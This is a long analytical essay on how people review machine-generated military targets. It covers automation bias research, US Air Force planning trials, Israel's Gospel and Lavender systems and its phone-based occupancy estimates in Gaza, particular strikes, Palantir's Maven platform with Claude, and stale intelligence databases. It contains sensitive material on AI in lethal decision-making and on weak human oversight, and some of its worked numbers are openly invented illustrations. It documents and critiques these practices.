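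### Rejecting correct advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice from the AI in 44.4 percent of the easier rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent. These figures would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias, but they appear to include everyone who did not switch after correct advice, even people who had already given the right answer.

The totals support this reading. The AI's advice was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or roughly 258. If all 229 rejections the researchers recorded were real, the cadets refused correct advice almost nine times out of ten. That is hard to believe, because they had got most of the practice rounds right without help. The true rate of aversion is probably much lower, but the published totals don't show it.

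The better evidence for algorithm aversion comes from civilian forecasting. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They seemed to lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

Similarly, an analyst who has spent a day dismissing 40 false alarms from software that looks for schools may dismiss the next warning without opening the image. Very reliable software has the opposite effect, leading people to trust it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

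Reviewers told to be more sceptical might therefore catch more of the software's wrong recommendations but also ignore more of its correct warnings. Telling them which kinds of output have usually been wrong would be more useful.

### Six thousand options an hour

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), of software that helped staff plan operations. The second and third trials covered the choice of weapons, aircraft and routes, but neither required anyone to check whether a target was military.

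The Air Force claimed that software in the first trial made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). For the second trial, seven teams had two weeks to build tools that matched weapons to targets. Officials described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" in the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

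That September, Major General Robert Claude gave reporters a more cautious account of the second trial. He said people had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software had produced ten in about eight seconds, but not all of the software's plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasted his remarks with the enthusiastic official press release.

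Breaking Defense calculated that the software was about 400 times faster per plan, but this leaves out the time needed to check the plans. If an officer spent one minute checking each of the ten plans, the job would take just over ten minutes and the software would be about five times faster. At ten seconds per solution, one person would need almost 17 hours to review what one company's program produced in an hour. Staff would probably look only at the options the software ranked highest, so a ranking error could hide a better option.

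The software did much better in the third trial, in September 2025. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account, reports that 97 percent of the best tool's options were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were viable. This compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Air Force training does not usually cover this kind of scenario, which may partly explain the low human score.

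The simulation also could not fully include the weather, so organisers added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The trial was therefore a limited test of the kind of error Claude had described. Henley does not give the number of participants or the scores for the weaker tools.

Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that people always plan better than machines. A person faced with an unfamiliar problem and a deadline may produce several bad plans and have no time to improve them. But good performance at choosing weapons and routes is weak evidence that a machine can recognise a clinic. Wood, Robbins and colleagues argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another. Favourable results may not carry over either.

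### Looking for something rare

Most entries on a target list are presumably correct, and this makes the wrong ones harder to spot. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published an experiment in *Nature* in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. Volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one picture in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

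The volunteers had no deadline, but as tools became rarer, they gave up sooner and reported that there was nothing there. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff later suggested that many of these misses were hasty key presses, since most of the effect disappeared in their experiment when volunteers could correct their previous answer. Wolfe's group then found that volunteers still missed some rare objects in more realistic pictures of luggage, even when they could correct mistakes.

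In further experiments, Wolfe and his colleagues reduced the problem by giving volunteers short practice sessions in which targets were common and they learned at once whether they were right. Airports use a related method, in which X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags. A command could do something similar by putting known schools with false military labels in a practice queue, then telling analysts which ones they missed.

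These experiments are only a rough guide to reviewing buildings. The pictures always showed the tool, so a volunteer who looked carefully enough could find it. A satellite image of a barracks converted into a school may show no sign of the school, so an analyst could miss the error even after studying the image for hours.

### A thousand sites and one analyst

An invented example shows how false alarms and lack of time can combine. Suppose a command has a list of 1,000 sites, ten of which are civilian buildings that the database wrongly records as military. It runs a quick check, perhaps comparing the list with public maps. The check catches 90 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other sites:

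flags = 0.90 × 10 + 0.05 × 990 = 9 + 49.5 ≈ 59

Only nine of these flags are right. If one analyst needs ten minutes to settle each flag, reviewing them all takes about ten hours. With three hours before the attack, an analyst who takes the flags in random order reaches 18 and finds about three of the ten errors. Of the other seven, the quick check missed one, and the analyst never opened the flags for the remaining six.

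The table gives the average result for different amounts of time, assuming that the analyst always reaches the right answer.

| Analyst's time | Flags reviewed | Errors found | Errors left if unreviewed sites are attacked | Sites delayed if unreviewed flags must wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 | 0.9 | 9.1 | 53 |
| 3 hours | 18 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 41 |
| 6 hours | 36 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 23 |
| 10 hours | 59 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

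The quick check is worth running because one analyst would need about 167 hours to review all 1,000 sites. It also raises the proportion of the analyst's queue that is errors from 1 percent to about 15 percent. If Wolfe's results apply to this kind of work, the analyst should overlook fewer of the errors that reach the queue.

The analyst could do better by starting with the sites that have the strongest warnings, such as those a public map labels as schools. The command could also assign more people. Four analysts could finish the queue in about two and a half hours.

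If no more staff are available, the commander can postpone attacks on the 41 sites with unreviewed flags. That would delay about 4 percent of the list and leave only the one error that the quick check missed. Each unreviewed flag arguably also triggers the legal presumption that the site is civilian. In this example, a commander who attacked those sites anyway could not easily blame the remaining errors on a lack of time, since all but the most urgent attacks could have waited.

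### Two reviews of the same record

Adding a second review seems an obvious way to catch more errors. If each review misses 10 percent of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1 percent, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. When the mistakes are related, the second review adds less. For two reviews with the same miss rate, the general formula is

P(both miss) = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here m is the miss rate and r is the correlation between the two reviews' misses. A correlation of 0 means the misses are unrelated, and 1 means both reviews miss exactly the same errors. With a miss rate of 10 percent, both reviews miss 1 percent of errors when r is 0, 5.5 percent when r is 0.5 and 10 percent when r is 1.

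Two analysts who read the same outdated record will tend to miss the same errors, however careful they are. The reviews before the Belgrade embassy bombing all failed this way.

Automation bias also makes errors overlap, because a person who has seen the software's answer may repeat its mistakes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the software and an analyst would each miss 10 percent of errors alone. If the analyst drops one correct objection in five after seeing that the software disagrees, the analyst will miss 28 percent of the errors that the software missed (the original 10 percent plus a fifth of the other 90). Together they then miss 2.8 percent of all errors, compared with 1 percent if their mistakes were independent. That is still much better than either alone, so biased reviewers can be useful as long as they have some evidence of their own.

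A command can make reviews more independent by having the second analyst record a judgement before seeing the software's label or the database entry, as participants did in the aircraft experiments. The analyst also needs a source other than the database, such as someone who knows the town. Kahn and colleagues cite research indicating that the most effective designs against automation bias encourage people to verify the output independently.

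Staff in a hurry may not look for a separate source, because doing so takes longer than rereading the file. Boussemart and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people under time pressure searched less thoroughly and first ignored whatever they thought least important. An analyst who already believes a site is a barracks has little reason to consider a list of local schools important.

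## 2023–2025: building targets in Gaza

Most public information about how quickly people review a machine's suggestions in a real war comes from Gaza. After Hamas-led groups attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, Israel began a bombing campaign that, according to its army, had hit 15,000 targets by 10 November. Israeli intelligence staff found some of these targets with the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a decision-support system that recommends buildings and other structures as targets.

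Outsiders have not been able to inspect the Gospel. The evidence consists of army statements, interviews with intelligence staff (nearly all unnamed), and some data the army apparently put online by mistake. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the army used such tools more for speed than for accuracy. It also accepts that nobody can fully check the reported claims without access to the systems.

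### How the Gospel suggests a building

The army's public account, IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, describes the Gospel as a tool that combines many separate datasets and then suggests physical objects that are more likely to be linked to an armed group. The army says its analysts generally draw on satellite and aerial images, intercepted communications, informants, enemy documents and public information, but it does not say which of these the Gospel uses.

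On this account, an analyst examines the basis for each suggestion, consults other sources where relevant, and decides whether the object meets the legal definition of a military objective. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the analyst's decision. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after a separate estimate of civilian harm.

Seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence spoke anonymously in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation with the Hebrew site Local Call. One former officer said a person looks over the targets before each attack but need not spend much time on them. Another source, who had worked in the army's targets division, said staff followed a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth and felt judged by how many targets they produced.

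The army replies that its rules forbid analysts to rely on a suggestion without examining it thoroughly. Both accounts could be true, since the army describes its rules and the sources describe what they saw colleagues do. The published rules don't set a minimum time for a review or require a fresh source in every case. The Gospel works from intelligence that analysts have already collected and categorised, so a review could be as circular as the database check before the Belgrade bombing.

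Part of the dispute is about the word "target". In November 2023 the army's spokesperson said the Gospel helped to "produce targets at a fast pace". According to the later account, the tool cannot generate targets on its own, because the army counts a suggestion as a target only after people approve it.

Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks the Gospel probably uses a method called positive-unlabelled learning. This is an inference from a 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using the method to find people. Developers start with examples that analysts have confirmed, such as known weapons stores, and a much larger set that nobody has classified. The program learns what distinguishes the confirmed examples from the rest. Under the usual assumptions, its score converts into a probability like this:

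P(military | data) = P(labelled | data) ÷ c

Here c is the share of all military buildings that analysts have found and labelled. Suppose a house has a 20 percent probability of being a labelled example. If analysts have found half of all military buildings, the probability that the house is military is 40 percent. If they have found only a quarter, it is 80 percent. Nobody knows the value of c, because nobody can count the hidden military buildings. The formula also assumes that the known buildings are typical of the hidden ones.

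A review of the 2021 Gaza war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a US think tank, reported that analysts had thrown away material on places they had examined and ruled out as targets. The system therefore had examples of targets but none of buildings that had turned out to be harmless. A program needs both to learn which suspicious-looking buildings are civilian. The institute's vice president hoped the army had since fixed this.

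### Fifty targets a year and a hundred a day

The best-known figure for the rise in targets comes from Aviv Kochavi, who led the army until early 2023. He told the Israeli news site Ynet that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that during the May 2021 war "this machine" produced 100 new ones in a day.

Kochavi was describing a targets division that had hundreds of staff as well as software, and he was comparing a quiet year with a war. According to NPR, the Gospel supplied only about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in 2021. The number of targets attacked also rose less steadily than his comparison might suggest. The totals below come from +972 Magazine, and the last column is calculated from them.

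| War | Targets attacked | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| October–November 2023 | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The army attacked fewer targets a day in 2021, when it first used the Gospel in combat, than in 2012. In 2023 it attacked about three times as many a day as in 2021 and continued for longer. Unnamed sources told +972 Magazine that in 2014 and 2021 the air force had run out of targets of military value within weeks. Software that produced targets faster would help to remove that limit.

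A wider definition of a target would leave fewer buildings treated as civilian. One security official said that in earlier operations the army did not regularly mark the homes of junior Hamas members for bombing. The army's figures for the first five days of the 2023 war classify 1,329 of 2,687 targets as "power targets", which include high-rise blocks and public buildings. Sources who had worked on such targets in the past said their main purpose was to put pressure on civilians. One recalled being told to look for towers where half a floor had some connection to Hamas. The air force's chief of staff, Omer Tishler, replied that every attack had a legitimate military target.

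Software could correctly find a Hamas office on the tenth floor of a tower, but destroying the tower could still be unlawful. Human Rights Watch notes that the law of war has no category of "power target", so the ordinary legal tests still apply to each building.

The pace alone does not prove that reviews were rushed. If 100 members of the targets division had each reviewed for eight hours a day, they could have spent almost two hours on each of the 429 daily targets. Nobody has published how many people did this work or how long they took, so the claim that they rushed depends on what the unnamed sources remember.

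### How a name leads to a house

A building can also be struck because of who lives there. Lavender, another Israeli system, rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. According to +972 Magazine's podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a source told its reporter Yuval Abraham that this led the army to homes because it could list perhaps a few hundred rocket launchers, tunnels and bases, but could look for 40,000 houses if it suspected 40,000 people of being militants.

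The army says Lavender is a database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and that being listed in it is not enough to make someone a target. Abraham's sources say it worked as a kill list early in the war. They also describe a tool called "Where's Daddy?", which alerts staff when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm other technical details.

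The widely repeated figure of 20 seconds concerns the review of Lavender's names. One unnamed source in Abraham's 2024 article, in a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each person, only to check that the target was male. Abraham spoke to six officers for the article, and says he wants at least three sources for a claim that rests only on testimony and often finds four or five. But the figure is one man's description of his own routine, and does not show the army's average or the time anyone spent on the Gospel's buildings.

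The army says analysts must independently check that a person meets the legal definition of a target. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that in both accounts, software gathers the material and a human then looks at it. The accounts differ on how much analysis the human does.

Even if the army checked the name carefully, it could still hit the wrong house. An unnamed officer quoted by Common Dreams described cases in which a suspect had given his phone to someone else and the army followed the phone to that person's home. Checking that the target was male might catch the error if a man had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his brother. Another source, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), said the army had often attacked a house when the intended person was not there.

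These errors add up. Abraham's sources said that about 10 percent of Lavender's identifications were wrong, a claim that The Conversation sets beside the army's denials. Suppose, with two further numbers invented for the example, that the army has the right address for 90 percent of the real fighters, and that 90 percent of those are at home when the bomb lands:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

More than a quarter of the strikes would then miss their intended fighter. +972 Magazine cites one case that Amnesty International investigated. On 10 October 2023, a strike on an apartment building in Gaza City's Sheikh Radwan district killed 40 people. Amnesty found that a Hamas member lived on an upper floor but was out at the time. Its finding does not show whether Lavender or the Gospel contributed to the strike.

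A house does not become a military objective merely because a fighter sleeps in it. The attacker may target the fighter, but whether the strike is legal then depends heavily on the estimate of how many other people are inside.

### Estimating how many people are inside

Israeli planners often made this estimate without looking at the building. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* describes the method from press reports. The army had divided Gaza into 620 sectors, each the size of several city blocks. A system estimated how many phones were active in each sector and compared the number with the pre-war level. Officers then assumed that people had left every building in the sector at the same rate:

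people in a building = pre-war residents × (active phones in the sector now ÷ active phones before the war)

If half the phones had gone from a sector, a house with ten pre-war residents would count as holding five people.

The fullest account of the method comes from a New York Times investigation in December 2024. The newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped select or approve targets, according to GDN Online. The investigation described a "crude statistical model" that relied mainly on phone use instead of extensive surveillance of individual buildings, ThePrint reported. The army acknowledged to the Times that it had changed its rules of engagement but said its methods were lawful, according to JTA. The army has also said publicly that its staff assess each strike individually, using all the information reasonably available.

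The estimate can be right for a neighbourhood but badly wrong for one building. Suppose a sector has 20 buildings, each with ten residents before the war. Half of the 200 residents leave, and the phone data show this correctly. But 60 of the 100 who stay have moved into one building because it has thick walls and a working well.

| | Estimated people | People actually there |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded building | 5 | 60 |
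| Other 19 buildings together | 95 | 40 |
| Whole sector | 100 | 100 |

The Times reported that in the first weeks of the war, mid-ranking officers could approve many strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. An officer who respected that limit could approve an attack on the crowded building because the estimate is five civilians, even though the actual number is three times the limit.

On 31 October 2023, a strike without warning destroyed the eight-storey Al-Mohandseen building in Nuseirat, in the part of Gaza where Israel had told northerners to flee. Residents told +972 Magazine that displaced families were sheltering there, and a list of pre-war residents could not have included them.

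Missing phones can also distort the estimate. Children's lack of phones has little effect if families leave together, because the method compares phone use with its earlier level rather than counting one person per phone. Power cuts have a larger effect. If half of the people who stayed in the invented sector could not charge their phones, the system would estimate that only a quarter of the residents remained, and its estimate for the crowded building would fall to between two and three people.

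The population figures may also have been old. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what looked like operational data in the source code of the army's evacuation website. For each of the 620 sectors, the data included civilian movements, a running total of attacks, and population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. The organisation could not confirm how the army had used the data. It said it had sent the army questions that month and had received no answer by September.

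Officers with direct knowledge disagreed about how accurate the estimates were. A senior Israeli military source told the Guardian that the measure of how many people had left was "very accurate". Some of +972 Magazine's sources said in 2023 that the army knew how many civilians were in every home. By April 2024, sources were telling Abraham that the counts were often wrong (Fortune, 2024), and the copy of his article in the AI Incident Database describes software that miscounted civilians. All of these sources were unnamed. A number in every target file could easily have given officers the impression that they knew who was inside, even when nobody had checked the number.

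Just Security compares the method with the Allies' estimate of German tank production in the Second World War. Allied statisticians used serial numbers from captured tanks to estimate that Germany was making 246 a month. The true figure was 245, while conventional intelligence had put it at 1,400. Errors about individual tanks did not matter because the Allies wanted a total, but a commander about to bomb one house needs the number for that house.

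The same article argues that Israel could have observed buildings before striking them, since Gaza is only about 25 miles long and Israeli drones watched all of it around the clock. A brief look could still have missed people, as three days of surveillance in Mosul had missed more than a hundred in one house. But it would have given officers a chance to notice a crowd using a building that should have held five people.

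Checks after strikes would have shown how far the estimates were off, but according to Just Security, the army rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed. Sylvia (2025) also lists the lack of assessment after operations among the main concerns about Israel's targeting tools. Such a check would have to look at the largest errors, because the average error can be zero, as it is across all 20 buildings in the invented sector.

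### When a school becomes a shelter

The same multiplication would give zero for a school, which has no pre-war residents, however many families were sleeping in its classrooms. There is no public evidence that the army applied the formula to schools, and the evacuation map it showed journalists marked hospitals, mosques and shelters separately. But the example shows that a building's recorded function can be a poor guide to how many people are in it.

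Israel's campaign displaced about 1.9 million people, 90 percent of Gaza's population, according to Human Rights Watch. Many moved into schools. By July 2024, Khadija school in Deir al-Balah sheltered more than 4,000 people and housed a field hospital. If a target database still listed it only as a school, analysts could have seen that the building was protected but might have assumed it was empty at night and during the holidays.

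At about 4:40 a.m. on 10 August 2024, Israeli munitions hit al-Tabaeen school in Gaza City during dawn prayers. Roughly 6,000 displaced people were living there, and witnesses estimated that 250 were in the prayer hall. Gaza's health authorities reported at least 80 deaths.

The army said that it knew the school was a shelter, and that it attacked because Hamas and Islamic Jihad were using it as a headquarters. It named 19 people, then another 12, who it said were fighters killed in the strike, and it called the reported death toll inflated. Hamas denied that any armed men were there. The Euro-Mediterranean Human Rights Monitor, a Geneva-based group, investigated at the site and checked names against the population register. It said that three of the listed men had died in earlier attacks and that nine others were civilians, some known to oppose Hamas.

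The main question remains unresolved because the army has not released the intelligence behind the strike. The disputed names weaken the army's case but do not prove that no fighters were present. Even a correct list of fighters would not prove that they were running a headquarters there. If all 31 names were right and 80 people died, at least 49 of the dead were not on the army's list.

Aerial images help little with either question. The army published aerial photographs from before and after the attack to show that the school had not suffered severe damage, but a small bomb that passes through a roof and explodes in a full room can kill dozens of people and leave the outer walls standing. Any real doubt before the attack about what the men were doing there would have triggered the presumption of civilian status.

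### A camera at Nasser hospital

On 25 August 2025, Israeli tank shells hit Nasser hospital in Khan Younis, in southern Gaza. More shells struck an outside staircase about nine minutes later, after rescuers and reporters had gathered there. At least 20 people died, including five journalists.

The next day the army said its soldiers had identified a camera that Hamas had placed at the hospital to watch them. It also said six of the dead were militants. The chief of staff ordered a further inquiry into how the attack had been authorised. In September, Reuters reported that the camera was its own. Hussam al-Masri, a cameraman working for the agency, had been running a live broadcast from the staircase when the first shell killed him. He had filmed from there dozens of times since May, and often covered the camera with a prayer cloth to protect it from heat and dust. An Israeli military official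 told Reuters that drone footage had shown the camera, and said the cloth was one reason for suspicion.

If Reuters is right, the soldiers correctly recognised a camera but were wrong about whose it was. More drone video might not have helped, because a news crew and a Hamas lookout could both return to the same high staircase day after day. The live broadcast was better evidence, because anyone who compared it with the view from the staircase could have worked out who was filming. A call to the hospital or the agency might also have established whose camera it was, and the army had described no emergency that would have ruled out such a call.

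Neither the army's summary nor the Reuters investigation mentions a role for AI. In 2026, Haaretz reported from internal army documents that Israel had equipped its Hermes drones with software that detects and classifies targets, and had used those drones extensively over Gaza. Software may therefore have contributed to other strikes based on drone video, but this isn't evidence that it did at Nasser.

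## 2020–February 2026: the Maven Smart System and the database it drew on

The US military had Palantir's Maven Smart System when it entered the war with Iran in February 2026. Maven covers more of the targeting process than Israel's Gospel, which suggests buildings to analysts. It puts data from many sources on one map, where staff can choose a target, match it with a weapon and order the strike. But for a building that had been on file for years, staff still relied on a description entered in a much older database.

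### From a detection to an order

Palantir became the main contractor after Google left Project Maven in 2018. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, helped develop the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. MeriTalk (2024) dates the first to 2020. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a 90-day cycle in which developers changed the software and soldiers tested it. The exercises began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

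US Central Command, which later ran the campaign against Iran, was drawing on 179 data sources by 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, citing Manson's book. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* puts the number at more than 150. The sources include drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted communications and documents. Staff used to consult these on separate systems, and sometimes on printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor, Maven's first director, said in March 2026 that people had once spent 97 percent of their time collecting the data and 3 percent analysing it.

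The platform shows all of this on one map. Software searches the satellite images and drone video for objects such as vehicles and draws a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst then reviews the label. What users can see depends on their role and security clearance, so two people looking at the same town may see different information.

A fixed site can also enter the platform from existing records. If a barracks has been on file for years, its coordinates and the label "barracks" come from the record, and no detector has to find it. Errors in a building's recorded use enter the platform this way. The public demonstrations that CSIS describes start with a detection instead and end with a strike.

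Once staff have a proposed target, the platform ranks the aircraft, missiles or other weapons that could hit it. Staff compare the time each would need, its distance from the target and its fuel. The platform then sends the strike request up the chain of command for approval. After the strike, staff can watch the effects on video and store the damage assessment.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that this work had previously taken eight or nine systems. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, quotes him describing going from identifying a target to "actioning that target, all from one system". Fewer systems mean fewer chances to mistype a coordinate or lose a message. The Kunduz hospital might have survived if the gunship's new coordinates had gone automatically to a headquarters with the no-strike list.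 But each transfer between systems also gave another person a reason to look at the target, so a command that removes those transfers may need to add a deliberate check in their place.

### What Claude did on the platform

The platform also includes Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and the Pentagon expanded its work with Anthropic in a July 2025 contract. CSIS reports that Claude has powered the platform's language functions to date.

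CSIS also reviewed unpublished Palantir documents that describe these functions. One tool analyses documents that users upload. Another provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's own information, and a third lets staff build functions without writing code. A fourth helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies. None of these tools is described as checking what a building is used for, although an analyst could presumably ask.

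Claude's part in choosing targets is less well documented. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets such as radar stations or missile batteries, rank them by strategic importance and produce new lists after each round of strikes. He names no source for this. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier press reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets that day, so the reports may simply attribute the whole list to Claude, though many of those sites could have been in the target database for years.

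An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. This is consistent with Manson's remark to Carnegie that the models were speeding up decisions rather than finding targets in images. None of these accounts connects Claude's output to a particular building.

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed in 2026 over the terms of use. According to CSIS, Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Neither restriction covers how carefully a person must check a target before approving a strike.

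### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco makes the best-known claim about the platform's efficiency, that the XVIII Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Many people in the military regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in US history.

Probasco's evidence came from interviews with people who had built or used the platform and from watching a development exercise in June 2023. The claim therefore compares exercises with a war. Practice targets are uninhabited, and the organisers of an exercise know what each one is. The 2003 cell also handled urgent targets, so matching it is weak evidence of how well 20 people could keep thousands of records of fixed sites up to date.

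Later versions of the claim are stronger. Kahn and colleagues, citing Probasco, say the platform cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. This may be the staffing ratio of 2,000 to 20 restated as a time saving.

Something similar may have happened to another number. In 2024, Probasco described 1,000 decisions an hour, each to choose or dismiss a target, as a goal of army leaders. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) presents it as a current ability and attributes this to Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Its quotation from him nearly matches Probasco's description of the goal. If 20 people did share 1,000 decisions an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

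Claims about the Iran campaign concern actual operations, but they come from officials, some unnamed. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told the Los Angeles Times that preparing lists of proposed targets had taken hours in past conflicts, but that staff did much of this work in several minutes on the platform before the attack on Iran. The work includes assessing how the targets fit the operation's objectives. Vetting is separate, and the rules allow intelligence agencies ten working days for it, so the figure does not mean that staff checked each building in minutes.

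Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that officials said they used the platform to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. They also said it processes about 6 million pages of text a day. At a minute a page, reading that much would take 12,500 people working eight-hour shifts. Staff must therefore see most of the text as search results or summaries, if they see it at all.

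CSIS writes that the platform can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour, but gives no measurement of rigour. The software could improve rigour by freeing staff from spending nearly all their time collecting data, so they can spend more of it checking whether a site is still a barracks. A commander can also use the saved time to approve more targets. The published figures cover targets, staff and minutes, but not how many errors the reviewers caught.

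### Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

The military would need to know which strikes used the software before it could compare their errors with those of other strikes. After one death in Iraq, it could not say whether it had used the software in the strike.

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a deadly drone attack on a US base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. His brother Anmar identified the remains.

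Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped find the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said. In January 2025 the Air Force's chief of staff signed a condolence letter to the family, and that summer the Pentagon acknowledged one civilian casualty from the strikes. Airwars, working with The Independent, identified him as al-Rawi. His brother said the family received no compensation from the US military.

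When the reporters asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a military spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described. Both replies can be true only if the first means that investigators found no record of AI use, not that they had ruled it out. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

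Calling al-Rawi the first confirmed victim of an AI-assisted strike therefore overstates the evidence, and the article's title ends in a question mark. Even if software picked out the car, it may have done so correctly. Al-Rawi was a bystander on foot, and he could have died because nobody noticed him or waited for him to move away.

A platform that tracks a target from detection to damage assessment could store which detection started the process and who confirmed it, which should make such questions easier to answer. Whitworth said in 2025 that his agency had begun attaching a standard notice to AI-generated intelligence products. A notice on an image helps the next analyst, but investigators would also need a record linking that image to the strike.

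### Records that people update by hand

Maven's detectors may find a newly arrived truck, but a fixed site's official function comes from the MIDB. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) dates the database to the 1980s. A targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 still describes it as the authoritative source for all target and no-strike lists.

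Much of the upkeep is manual. An analyst who notices a new wall in an image has to work out what it means, find the right record and get the function code changed. Until then, every connected system receives the old code. In 2019, the Defense Intelligence Agency still kept its data on physical servers scattered over various networks, according to Route Fifty's *DIA preps for next-gen data environment* (2019).

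*Defense Intelligence* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the database could not meet current needs. It could not store everything that forces wanted, and it could not use machine learning or automation. Hundreds of other military systems drew on it, including the software for developing targets. The DIA nevertheless planned no significant upgrades because it was building a replacement.

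GAO also reported that only certain organisations could create or update records in each subject area. This protected the database from careless edits, but an analyst elsewhere who noticed that a school was recorded incorrectly had to persuade the organisation responsible for the record to change it.

People familiar with the systems told the Los Angeles Times that analysts also recorded remarks about images in at least two systems with no link to the MIDB, so the remarks never reached that database. They said the problem persisted in 2026. One of these remarks, from 2019, concerned the site in Minab. According to the April 2026 doctrine, "no single interoperable solution has emerged" for targeting, and staff should not rely on local databases.

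The DIA did not directly answer the newspaper's questions about these faults. A spokesperson said its analysts draw on every kind of intelligence source and work closely with the commands. That may describe the agency's work on high-priority countries fairly well, but records of other places could go unchecked for a long time. In the mid-2010s, as the US began fighting in Syria, a former senior intelligence official found that some targeting data was 10 or 20 years old. Staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand.

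In 2017, when relations with North Korea deteriorated, the agencies began a similar effort there. They had several thousand outdated targets to review and ordered new satellite images. Updating the critical information took more than a year. The effort shows that the military could bring neglected records up to date before a possible war if it started early enough and assigned enough people. Software that assembles a strike list in minutes does not shorten this work unless it also helps analysts check the sites.

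### Why the replacement is late

The DIA began developing the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS) in 2018. Its director at the time, Robert Ashley, wanted a first working version within three years and preferably two, according to Inside Defense. The agency released a basic module for infrastructure in May 2020. In March 2021 it released one for military units and their equipment, according to Defense News' *Defense Intelligence Agency continues progress on MARS database* (2021). MARS was part of a $690 million contract the agency awarded to Northrop Grumman.

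The full system was repeatedly delayed. In late 2023 the DIA's next director, Scott Berrier, expected it in 2025, according to ExecutiveGov (2023). In October 2024 officials told Defense One (2024) that it would be about a year late. The programme's manager later gave a date of early 2026, after which the agency would retire the MIDB, according to Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*. In June 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that the switch was years behind schedule and that both systems were in use, with the old one still authoritative.

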